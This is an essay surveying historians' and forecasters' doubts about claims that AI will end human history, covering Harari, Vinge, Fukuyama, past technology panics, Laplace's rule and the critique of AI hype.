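# Will AI end human history? The doubts of historians and forecasters

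## What "the end of human history" means

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will end human history is a prediction about what will happen to people once machines equal or surpass them at mental work. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers made early versions of it in the twentieth century. It reached a mass audience in 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Many historians, economists and forecasters doubt it. The two sides often argue about different things, because "the end of human history" can refer to several predictions, and a good reason to reject one may not apply to the others.

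The best-known wording comes from Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. On 12 September 2023 he told an audience at the CogX festival in London that the world was potentially facing "the end of human history—the end of the period dominated by human beings", as Taylor reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023). He had used the phrase that spring in an essay for *The Economist*, where he wrote, "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." MindBlog (2023) reproduced the passage, in which Harari describes history as the interaction between biological needs, such as food and sex, and cultural creations, such as religions and laws. On this account, there would still be events, laws and stories, but people would no longer be their main creators.

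"The end of human history" is not a prediction that everyone dies. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, Harari first distinguishes his worry from the older fear of machines that use physical means to kill, enslave or replace people. In London, though, he mixed the two. He compared AI to an alien species that takes away people's power to control the world, and a little later he said of humanity's poor record with new technology, "Maybe we don't survive it this time."

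### Five claims under one phrase

The plainest reading of "the end of human history" is human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement warning of this, whose signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, write that UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded within two weeks and treated the warning as the shared view of experts, although they disagreed.

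Nobody would be left to confirm an extinction forecast, so people can test it only if it gives a date and they survive past it. According to Taylor, almost half of survey respondents at a Yale meeting of chief executives in the summer of 2023 thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, or between 2028 and 2033. Surviving past 2033 would not necessarily prove them wrong, since the danger may have been real even if it never came to pass. A probability forecast, such as 5% by 2100, is even harder to refute because one outcome cannot show that 5% was the wrong number.

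Loss of human control means that people survive but no longer make the decisions that shape events. Harari's phrase about the period of human dominance fits this reading best. He also gave a loose timetable, saying that people had "five, 10, 30" years left in control, which means until 2028, 2033 or 2053. The claim would be true if people tried to reverse important decisions, by shutting down a system, withdrawing a weapon or repealing a policy, and kept failing because machines prevented it or because no institution could run without them. On Harari's longest timetable, it would be false if voters, governments and companies were still overruling AI systems on important matters in 2053 and their decisions held. People have never had full control of events (nobody controls a financial panic, for example), so the claim has to mean a loss relative to the partial control they have now. If that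 loss were slow, there might be no date on which anyone could say it happened.

Change beyond prediction is the oldest of the five meanings in this literature. It is usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, but the wording comes from a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/*x* does at zero. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood, so it does not settle towards any value. Ulam does not indicate whether the two men meant the term this strictly. He also writes that von Neumann's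 forecasts of events before and during the Second World War were mostly right, but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately after the war was wrong.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, turned von Neumann's remark into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and could arise in four ways: a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a close coupling of people with machines, or improved human biology. Such minds would design still better ones, a process the statistician I. J. Good had already named an "intelligence explosion". Vinge observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

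In the summary at the head of his paper, he predicted that the means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if the event never came. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever wake up, and people would remember a golden age that was also an end of progress.

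The long-range future has always been "beyond prediction", but Vinge adds that the period we can predict is shrinking. He says science-fiction writers could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead but now found the unknowable close by, and he could offer only analogies for the world a month or two after the event. This part of the claim would be true if people with good records at forecasting the coming year, on questions such as elections or prices, began to do no better than chance. Vinge's version would be false if they still beat chance in the early 2030s. The idea still has appeal. Mint's *The end of history as a guide* holds that the past is fast becoming a less reliable guide to the future.

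Vinge's paper shows how easily the claims can be combined. He calls the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control", names physical extinction as one possible result, and suggests that extinction may not be the most frightening one, given how people treat animals. These claims are separate, since people could lose the ability to predict but still be able to decide, at least for a while.

The claim that AI will speed up economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did is the easiest to check, since statisticians publish growth figures every year. Before industrialisation, the world economy's long-run growth was a few tenths of 1% a year at most; in recent decades it has been 3% or 4%. That is roughly a tenfold rise, and another would bring growth to about 30% a year. An economy growing at 3% doubles in 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen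 times as large after ten. The claim would be true if world output grew at about 30% a year for several years running, long enough to rule out a rebound from a slump. It would be false if growth were still in single figures on the date its proponents chose.

Forecasters have not agreed on a time frame. Fisher and Severini cite economists who think AI may transform productivity in the coming decades, especially if it reaches human level. They also cite Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who found a small effect but limited his estimate to ten years. Ordinary growth in 2034 would therefore bear out Acemoglu's estimate without refuting someone who predicted a transformation by 2050.

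The remaining claim uses the same words but means something very different. In *Have we reached the end of history?* (1989), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. By "end" he meant a direction or goal, and he told Mounk, in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, that today one would replace "history" with "modernization" or "development". He took the idea from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who taught in Paris and who said, half playfully, that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia and carried the principles of the French Revolution abroad. Wars and coups after 1989 therefore don't refute Fukuyama's claim, but a lasting rival to liberal democracy would. He accepts a test of that sort, saying he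 was wrong if in fifty years, or even a generation, the United States has decayed into disorder and China is still a world leader. More recently he suggested to Prospect a version that would be much harder to refute, in which the end of history may be "a sort of cyclical thing" where societies try illiberal government, find out how bad it is and return to liberal democracy.

AI counts against an end of history in Fukuyama's sense. He told Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that technology drives history, so political forms cannot settle while technology keeps changing. Even if Fukuyama's 1989 claim was premature, that is no reason to think Harari is wrong, and the mockery of Fukuyama's title is not evidence about AI.

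### Three test cases

Three imagined futures show where the definitions come apart.

| Claim | Economy grows 30% a year under elected governments | People hold office but follow machine advice on everything | Catastrophe that most people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Loss of human control | No, while elections still change policy | Yes, unless people still set the goals | No |
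| Change beyond prediction | Perhaps | Not necessarily | Only for a time |
| Break in growth | Yes | Only if growth also jumps | No |
| End of ideological rivalry | Consistent with it | In form only | Left open |

The fast-growing economy is, on the face of it, only a break in growth, though it may also make the future unpredictable. Output would nearly triple within a four-year term of office, and a law that suited the economy at the start of the term might be useless by the end. Fukuyama told Walker that institutions have always adapted to new technology after a lag, and that he expects a longer lag this time because the technology moves faster. If the lag grew long enough, elections would still take place but would decide less and less. Growth could therefore lead to a loss of control, but only if institutions fell that far behind, and someone who predicts fast growth would still have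 to argue that they will.

The hardest case to judge is one in which parliaments still sit and ministers still sign, and no machine has seized power, but the officials always follow a machine's advice. They could refuse it, but an observer can learn very little about who decides from a power that no one ever uses. The British monarch can in law refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and nobody concludes that the monarch governs. The officials may still be in control if they set the goals. A minister who tells a department what to achieve, and accepts its every recommendation on how, has not lost control of the department. Whether people remain in control therefore depends on whether they could change the aims and have the change last, which an observer could find out only when they tried. Fukuyama suspects that people will eventually let machines make life-and-death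 decisions, and he sees a much sharper problem there than in the information processing that computers already do.

The same case is awkward for Fukuyama's own thesis. He told Mounk that communist states could provide jobs, incomes and health care, but that people most resented having no say in how they were governed. A democracy that passed every decision to machines would still hold elections, but its citizens would lose the say in government that, in Fukuyama's view, made elections satisfying.

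A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would meet none of the definitions, because more than seven billion people would be alive and still in charge of what remained. It would also be the worst event on record. Harari allows for this, saying that even if humanity comes through, hundreds of millions of lives may be lost on the way. Refuting all five claims would show that human history continues, but not how many people would die.

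### Some terms, and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the kind of AI that the predictions depend on. Fisher and Severini deliberately define it loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of different tasks. Other writers require better-than-expert performance in nearly every occupation, so a system could meet the loose definition and fail the strict one. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. People who treat AI as a general-purpose technology usually expect large effects that take decades to arrive.

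A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one, and a base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred within that set. Much of the dispute is about which set to use. The base rate of human extinction is zero among earlier machines that caused alarm, such as the steam engine and the aeroplane, both of which Harari mentions. Vinge's best analogy was instead the rise of human beings among the other animals, which left those animals with little control over what happened next. That class has only one member, so its base rate is no more reliable than the analogy. Neither choice of class is a calculation error, and more data on steam engines would not show which one to use.

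A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, most of which resolve within a year or so. Nobody has yet been able to check whether this accuracy carries over to questions about the end of the century.

As of October 2026, AI systems converse fluently, write software, and carry out some long tasks without supervision, and developers use them to help build their successors. People disagree about whether the best of them amount to AGI, and the answer depends on the definition. Mint cites falling error rates and systems that rewrite their own code as signs of a sharp break. With four years left in Vinge's window, people still run governments and companies, and the world economy grows at about its usual rate.

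### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, sort the participants by whether they think AI will transform society at all, a question they regard as coming before whether it will do good or harm. Transformationalists think that it will and that AGI is approaching. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much its members think anyone can know.

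Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Vinge is one, because he thought competition would drive the work forward even if every government feared the result. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher, is another. He predicts a singularity in the mid-2040s, based on what he regards as a law of accelerating progress that goes back to the Big Bang. Weak transformationalists think the change is only likely. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, expects it if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence is feasible, and he thinks both conditions probably hold.

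Weak sceptics accept that one can forecast technology over long periods but disagree about the shape of the curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that growth under competition meets limits and flattens into an S-shape. His method has also failed at times. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, though he offered this as a rough illustration. In the United States the figure is now about 92% and still rising. Strong sceptics, among whom Fisher and Severini place Acemoglu and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, think such long-range forecasts have little meaning, or at least deserve far less attention than the next few years.

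Fisher and Severini trace these positions to three questions that, in their view, no experiment will settle:

- Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise one? The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that anyone could build a mind without understanding what a mind is. Others point to the speed of transistors, tens of millions of times that of neurons.
- Over what span of time does prediction make sense? Kurzweil works with the age of the universe and Acemoglu with a decade.
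- What path does technology follow? Fisher and Severini compare the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold up further progress, with the growth of innovations (I) that clear them. If B > I, progress stagnates. If B = I, it stays steady. If B < I, each innovation makes the next one cheaper, and the result is a singularity.

They conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because to expect AGI soon one must give a favourable answer to all three, and to call it inevitable one must be certain of all three. This is a fair point against Kurzweil, but it has less force against the more modest claims. Humans could lose control without runaway progress, since the office-holders who follow machine advice could live in an economy where B = I. They could also lose control without a machine that thinks in Searle's sense, because officials can hand their decisions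 to a system that understands nothing. A sceptic who puts the chance of these outcomes near zero is also making a long-range forecast and needs to justify it.

Fisher and Severini describe the doubters as a collective reaction with no common doctrine. Searle and McGinn question whether a machine can have a mind. Acemoglu questions the size of AI's economic effect over ten years. Many historians deny that any technology, however capable, determines by itself what a society becomes. Others doubt the threat of extinction in particular. Taylor notes that more than 1,300 experts joined in August 2023 to calm fears of "evil robot overlords", and one of the three researchers often described as the godfathers of AI found the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Fukuyama, by contrast, expects AI to have huge consequences soon, but he compares forecasting them to asking Thomas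 Edison what people would do with electricity over the next hundred years. He told Walker that Edison would have foreseen "probably almost zero" of it.

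## Earlier predictions of this kind, and what their failure shows

Since at least the 1850s, people have predicted that some new machine would end war, wipe out civilisation or abolish the state. All three still exist. Many doubters treat this record as a strong reason to disbelieve the claims about AI. How much it proves depends on what the earlier predictors said and why they were wrong.

### The telegraph, the aeroplane, the bomb and the internet

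Samuel Morse, one of the telegraph's inventors, said at a London dinner in October 1856 that it would become "the bond of a firmer peace" among nations. The Earl of Carlisle, speaking in Ireland in 1857 at the start of the first attempt to lay a cable across the Atlantic, asked what excuse there could be for war when "the disarming message" could cross the ocean faster than lightning. Another enthusiast, quoted in The Globalist, thought it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". Bektaş observes in *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph* (2011) that Carlisle spoke as if all wars came from misunderstandings that faster messages could clear up.

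In 1887 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said the wish for a separate Irish parliament was a scientific absurdity, because Dublin could now send its grievances to London at 462 words a minute. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

The prediction that the telegraph would make people peaceful failed. Henry David Thoreau had expected as much in 1854, when he called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". A lasting Atlantic cable opened in 1866. Four years later Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, got the war he wanted with France by shortening a telegram about a meeting at Ems so that it read as an insult, then giving it to the press. In the Ottoman Empire, Bektaş writes, Sultan Abdülhamid II used the telegraph to collect his spies' reports and dismiss governors. The Young Turks, one of whose leaders had started out as a telegraph clerk, used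 the same network to organise against him. Bektaş accepts that by the 1890s the telegraph had broadly delivered the political, military and commercial benefits promised for it.

The aeroplane inspired both hope and terror. In 1929 Henry Ford expected aeroplanes, radio and film to lead to a "United States of the World". Three years later the House of Commons debated disarmament, and Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes the debate at length. Clement Attlee, then a Labour politician in opposition, said civilisation would perish unless governments restrained air warfare. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it.

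The military version of this fear was the "knock-out blow". According to *Facing Armageddon* (2008), a post by the historian Brett Holman on Airminded, people widely assumed that bombing would shatter essential services, cause mass panic and force Britain to surrender within days or weeks. In the worst month of the First World War, German raids had killed or seriously wounded about 600 people in Britain.

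Britain did not surrender. Bombing killed more than 51,000 British civilians during the Second World War and seriously injured 61,000, according to Copp's *Standing Up to the Blitz* (2017). When Holman plotted the real casualties against the predicted ones in Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), the Blitz was a tiny blip. Even the total for five and a half years of war was far below the forecast. Baldwin's generation was right, though, that air forces would set out to destroy cities, as they did in Dresden and Tokyo.

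Fear of bombing also shaped the response to the atomic bomb. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* shows that internationalists of the 1920s and 1930s had wanted an international body to regulate or even own the world's aircraft and to keep the peace with its own air force. After August 1945 they proposed the same scheme for atomic energy. In a 1946 book of essays, *One World or None*, atomic scientists warned that nations would destroy one another unless they gave control of the bomb to a world body. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have taken atomic research, materials and plants out of national hands. *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes like this can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology. Governments never agreed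 on one, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but nations did not destroy one another as the scientists had warned.

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had helped write early American nuclear policy. In lectures at Princeton in February 1963, he said that he and his colleagues had been following a myth. Because the bomb was such an enormous advance in physics, they had assumed that politics must change on the same scale, and had looked for what he called a "Grand Solution".

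Zaidi notes that enthusiasts of the 1980s and 1990s made similar arguments about the new technologies of their day. The best-known example is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a campaigner for online freedom, published in February 1996. He told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Governments went on to assert their authority online. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep users in France away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and China built a national system for filtering what its citizens can read. The number of United Nations member states has also grown, from 185 when Barlow wrote to 193 now.

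### From technology panics to an argument about AI

Psychologists have studied a related pattern, the repeated alarm over what new media do to children. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Later experts said similar things about comic books, television, video games and smartphones. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes four stages that repeat with each new medium:

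1. The public starts to worry about a new technology, often because people assume that it will act on everyone in the same way.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists begin almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Their answers come too late to guide policy. A newer technology arrives, and the worry moves on to that.

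Popular writers use this history to argue about AI. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine panics, from Socrates's objections to writing to fears about the internet and social media, and calls the historical record "lopsided". The AI researcher Yann LeCun has likened fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as algon33 mentions in *The Doomers Were Right*.

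In April 2026 Palladium published a more careful version by Ben Landau-Taylor, who leaves out bicycles and coffee and considers only predictions that technology would destroy civilisation or humanity. He finds none with a popular following before the First World War. British intellectuals worried in the 1860s that industry would fail when coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918 he finds one popular prediction after another: destruction by ever deadlier weapons in general, then by nuclear blasts, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities that blocks the sun and ruins harvests), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

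In his account, thinkers first show that a disaster is possible in principle, and then they or their followers slide into saying it will come soon. People give the disaster twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest. He does not claim that this pattern settles the matter for AI, and says each prediction must be judged on its technical merits.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People have made many predictions that a technology would end or remake history.
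2. Those predictions failed.
3. The claim that AI will end human history, whether by extinction, loss of human control or one of the other routes, is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So it is probably false.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that puts a number on this kind of inference. Suppose that every prediction of the kind has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that before anyone sees a result, all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the chance that the next prediction succeeds, one averages *p* over all its possible values and gives more weight to the values that fit the failures better:

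∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After ten failures, the next prediction has a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of coming true. After a hundred, the chance is 1/102, or about 1%. Both figures are low enough to call the prediction "probably false", but too high to ignore when the prediction is extinction, since a 1% chance of losing more than eight billion people is an expected loss of over eighty million.

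It is hard to choose *n*, the number of trials. In the 1932 debate a third member, Seymour Cocks, also warned that another war would crack civilisation. If bombers had destroyed Europe, he, Attlee and Baldwin would all have been right, so their warnings should probably count as one trial. Predictions about nuclear blast, fallout and nuclear winter might count as three trials or one.

One can also count years instead of predictions. After *n* years without an event, the same rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next *m* years. The table applies these ways of counting. Its last two rows are about human extinction from any cause by 2100, 74 years away.

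| What is counted | *n* | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten failed predictions | 10 | 8.3% |
| A hundred failed predictions | 100 | 1.0% |
| The eight popular predictions in Palladium, taken separately | 8 | 10% |
| The same eight, grouped as weapons in general, nuclear war and industry | 3 | 20% |
| Years since 1776, roughly the start of industry | 250 | 23% |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0.025% |

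Humanity survived throughout the periods in both of the last two rows, yet one answer is about 900 times the other. Choosing between them means deciding whether the dangers of the coming decades resemble those of the industrial age or those of the Stone Age, a question outside Laplace's rule. The rule also has an odd starting point, because with no record (*n* = 0) it gives the first ever prediction of the end of civilisation a 50% chance of being right. Most people would start with a much lower probability, which would make their final estimate lower too.

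### Did the predictions fail?

People who compile lists of failed predictions usually went looking for failures, so their lists don't show how often such predictions fail. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers such lists with a list of dangers that people took too lightly until they had done great harm, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the rising tension in Europe before 1914. Alexander argues that anyone using past panics as a guide would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has counted.

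Alexander thinks his own side also makes the mistake of arguing from a single example. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. A single mistaken prediction proves little about AI, whether it was a denial or an alarm. The coffee example is also shaky, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and according to Alexander, people who organised in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 in England and to the French Revolution.

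The end of a panic also doesn't prove that the fear was wrong. Orben writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases, and that people simply moved on to the next technology. Palladium makes a similar point about larger fears, which people stop discussing even though nobody has refuted the core arguments. When a fear fades, we learn how long people pay attention, but very little about the dangers of radio or climate change. Orben does not dismiss such fears. She thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and complains that researchers will be too slow to catch it. More recently, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University made that case for technologies from social media to AI in a report in *Science*.

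Some predictions on the lists have never been tested. Nuclear winter, for example, is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war. Palladium replies that the models behind it have done badly. Smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but dispersed faster than the models implied. That may be a reason to doubt the models, but it does not make nuclear winter a failed prediction.

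People may have prevented other predicted disasters by taking the warnings seriously. Palladium counts the pollution scare of the 1970s as one more apocalypse that never came, but also reports that most wealthy countries required factories to treat their waste in that decade, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Because of these changes, the absence of ruin does not prove wrong the people who predicted it if nothing changed. The lists of failed predictions are unfair because they do not separate these cases from plain mistakes like Thomson's about Ireland.

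### What follows from a failed prediction

Even if every prediction on the list had failed, those failures alone would not establish the conclusion about AI. Suppose a fortune-teller who has been wrong a hundred times says it will rain tomorrow. A sensible listener would ignore her and look at the sky. Her record is no reason to expect a dry day, unless she is wrong so reliably that one can bet against her. Similarly, the failures of Morse and Baldwin are a reason to give little weight to confident predictions as such, but the likelihood of the event still depends on the other evidence.

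History also contains great changes that almost nobody predicted. The people who began to plant cereals more than ten thousand years ago left no forecasts, and they could hardly have imagined the cities, kings and taxes that farming made possible. Industrialization was almost as unexpected. According to Palladium, only a few intellectuals around the 1770s grasped how much technical progress would matter. One was Benjamin Franklin, who saw early balloons, foresaw air power, and hoped that it would persuade rulers that war was folly. People have predicted breaks in history that didn't come and mostly failed to predict at least two that did, which suggests that they are bad at foreseeing such breaks, but not that the breaks never happen.

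Some who fear AI compare it with a new species arriving among less capable ones, rather than with the telegraph. Vinge preferred this analogy. The moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of the first human settlement. On that comparison, the base rate of disaster is far from zero. But choosing the moa is as selective as choosing the bicycle. Rats, dogs and chickens have multiplied enormously alongside people, and wheat covers more land than it ever did in the wild. Which comparison fits depends on whether AI systems can pursue aims of their own, as animals do.

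The older predictions share a weakness with some claims about AI. Carlisle was right that messages would cross the Atlantic in moments, and the atomic scientists were right about what the bomb could do to a city, but they were wrong about how people and governments would respond. Predictions that humans will lose control because officials will come to follow machine advice on everything also depend on how people respond, so the record is a good reason to be cautious about them. It is a weaker reason to doubt predictions that machines themselves will cause human extinction, because those depend less on how societies adapt.

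### Nobody records an extinction

A record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence about extinction than about anything else, because nobody would be left to write down a correct one. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth that each face ten dangers, and suppose each danger has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. About 350 of the planets survive, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35. Their historians find ten predictions of extinction, all of them false. On another thousand planets, where the ten dangers were imaginary, historians find the same thing. None of these historians can tell from the failed predictions alone which kind of planet they live on.

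This bias weakens the historical evidence only against the claim of extinction. If machines took control of events, or the economy began to grow by 30% a year, people would still be around to notice, so the absence of earlier cases is ordinary evidence against those claims. The record also provides some evidence about extinction. If technologies had often come close to killing everyone, we would expect history to include several disasters that killed a third or a half of humanity and left survivors to record them. No machine has caused a disaster on that scale. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people. In Europe the share was around 7%, which by Palladium's estimate is about the same as in the Thirty Years' War, when soldiers fought with pikes and muskets.

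### The bomb as the hard case

Doubters can fairly count the predictions about the atomic bomb among the failures. In *One World or None* (1946), scientists warned that the world would have to unite or be destroyed, and neither happened. Yet the danger they described was real, and on some days nuclear war came very close.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. According to one officer's later account, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo before others on board, including Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Some historians doubt the details. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false.

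The eighty-one years without a nuclear war since Nagasaki are not very reassuring either. With a 1% chance of war each year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through the whole period without one, and with a 2% chance each year, 19%. Laplace's rule, applied to this record, gives a 47% chance of a nuclear war by 2100. That estimate is no more reliable than the others in the table, but anyone who uses the rule to dismiss the risk from AI should accept it too. Survivorship bias has little effect here, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them.

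In his lectures, four months after the Cuban crisis, Lilienthal took back his belief that the bomb was a single problem with a single, total solution. He did not claim that it had turned out to be harmless. Later that year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. These were small measures by the standards of 1946, and nobody can say how much of the long peace is due to them, how much to fear of the bomb, and how much to luck.

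## Whether the motives behind a prediction count against it

Some doubters reply to predictions about AI by explaining why people make them. Scholars of religion point out that talk of a singularity follows the outline of Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Historians of technology point out that a warning about AI makes the product sound powerful, which helps whoever is selling it. Both observations are largely right, but they may not settle whether the predictions are true.

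### The religious pattern

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineering grew out of a religious hope. From about the ninth century, he wrote, some Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. Noble traced this hope from medieval monks through Francis Bacon to the people who built atomic weapons, rockets and AI, some of whom looked forward to freeing the mind from the body.

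Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more exact in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers feel out of place in the present world and expect a new world to replace it, along with new bodies fit to live there. In the ancient texts God raises the dead, whereas in Moravec's books people copy their minds into machines. The British philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), also treats Kurzweil's singularity as a new version of the old myth that one great event will interrupt history.

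Other AI writers sound just as religious. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a manifesto by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that offers an indefinite lifespan to people who "choose to leave biology behind and upload". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), the historian Thomas Haigh repeats the journalist John Herrman's comparison of the factions at OpenAI to "denominations within the same church".

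Religious language and commercial interest have often gone together. Morse, who stood to make money from the telegraph, opened the first American line with the message "What hath God wrought". Francis O. J. Smith, a congressman who had invested in the telegraph, thought it worthy of "religious reverence", as Luke Fernandez recounts in Salon's *From “holy hype” to AI sentience* (2023).

The religious pattern fits some claims about AI much better than others. Kurzweil's forecast has a date, a sudden change and eternal life. Harari's prediction that humans will lose control has no heaven and perhaps no last day. People who expect extinction predict a catastrophe without salvation. One can still call that an apocalypse, but a match this loose also fits real events. The Book of Revelation describes a great burning star falling from the sky, and an asteroid did fall sixty-six million years ago,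 killing all the dinosaurs except the birds.

### Alarm as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology. The critic accepts the company's claims about what its product can do but responds with dread instead of hope. The historian David Brock made a similar complaint in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in 2019. He called such fears "wishful worries", meaning worries about problems we would be lucky to have, and contrasted them with the "actual agonies" of the present.

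Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on the mass manipulation of emotions, which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* counts as a wishful worry. Campaigners then persuaded legislators to deal with the harm done by "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings.

Vinsel aimed his complaint at critics, including those with no product to sell. In 2024 he was still objecting that progressive academics prefer to study hyped technologies that few people use yet, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Others have applied his idea to the industry. The introduction to Vice's interview with him, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, suggests that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something". Haigh applies Vinsel's term to the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories included many senior managers. He grants in Communications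 of the ACM that it seems odd for an industry to call its own products enormously dangerous, but he thinks the warning reinforces the belief that AI matters more than anything else.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "deep hype", meaning a set of promises so large and so vaguely dated that nobody can yet check them. A promise with a near deadline disappoints people when the deadline passes, but a promise about the fate of civilisation can attract investors for much longer. In his view fear works as well as hope, because executives who warn of catastrophe can present themselves as humanity's guardians. But his account also depends on his claim that AGI is a fiction because it is not technically feasible, which is the point in dispute. If AGI is feasible, these executives could be right even if they are self-serving.

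### Seventy years of a brand

Haigh's history of the field is the best evidence that AI researchers have long been promoters. According to TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College first used the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract research funding. He also chose it to avoid association with cybernetics, an older science of control and communication, so that he would not have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

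In a talk titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh calls AI a brand, though he says he does not mean this as an insult. Researchers used the name to sell projects to funding agencies, degree programmes to students and, later, start-ups to investors. The name also made a small project look like a step towards a thinking machine. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations.

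The technology called "AI" has changed almost completely. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the term usually meant programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Researchers who worked on neural networks, which learn from examples, called their work pattern recognition or machine learning. After neural networks began to succeed in the 2010s, their developers adopted the name "AI". Haigh thinks they chose it because of its place in popular culture. He writes that everyone has seen a *Terminator* film, whereas a warning that "large language models will kill us all" would make people ask how, exactly.

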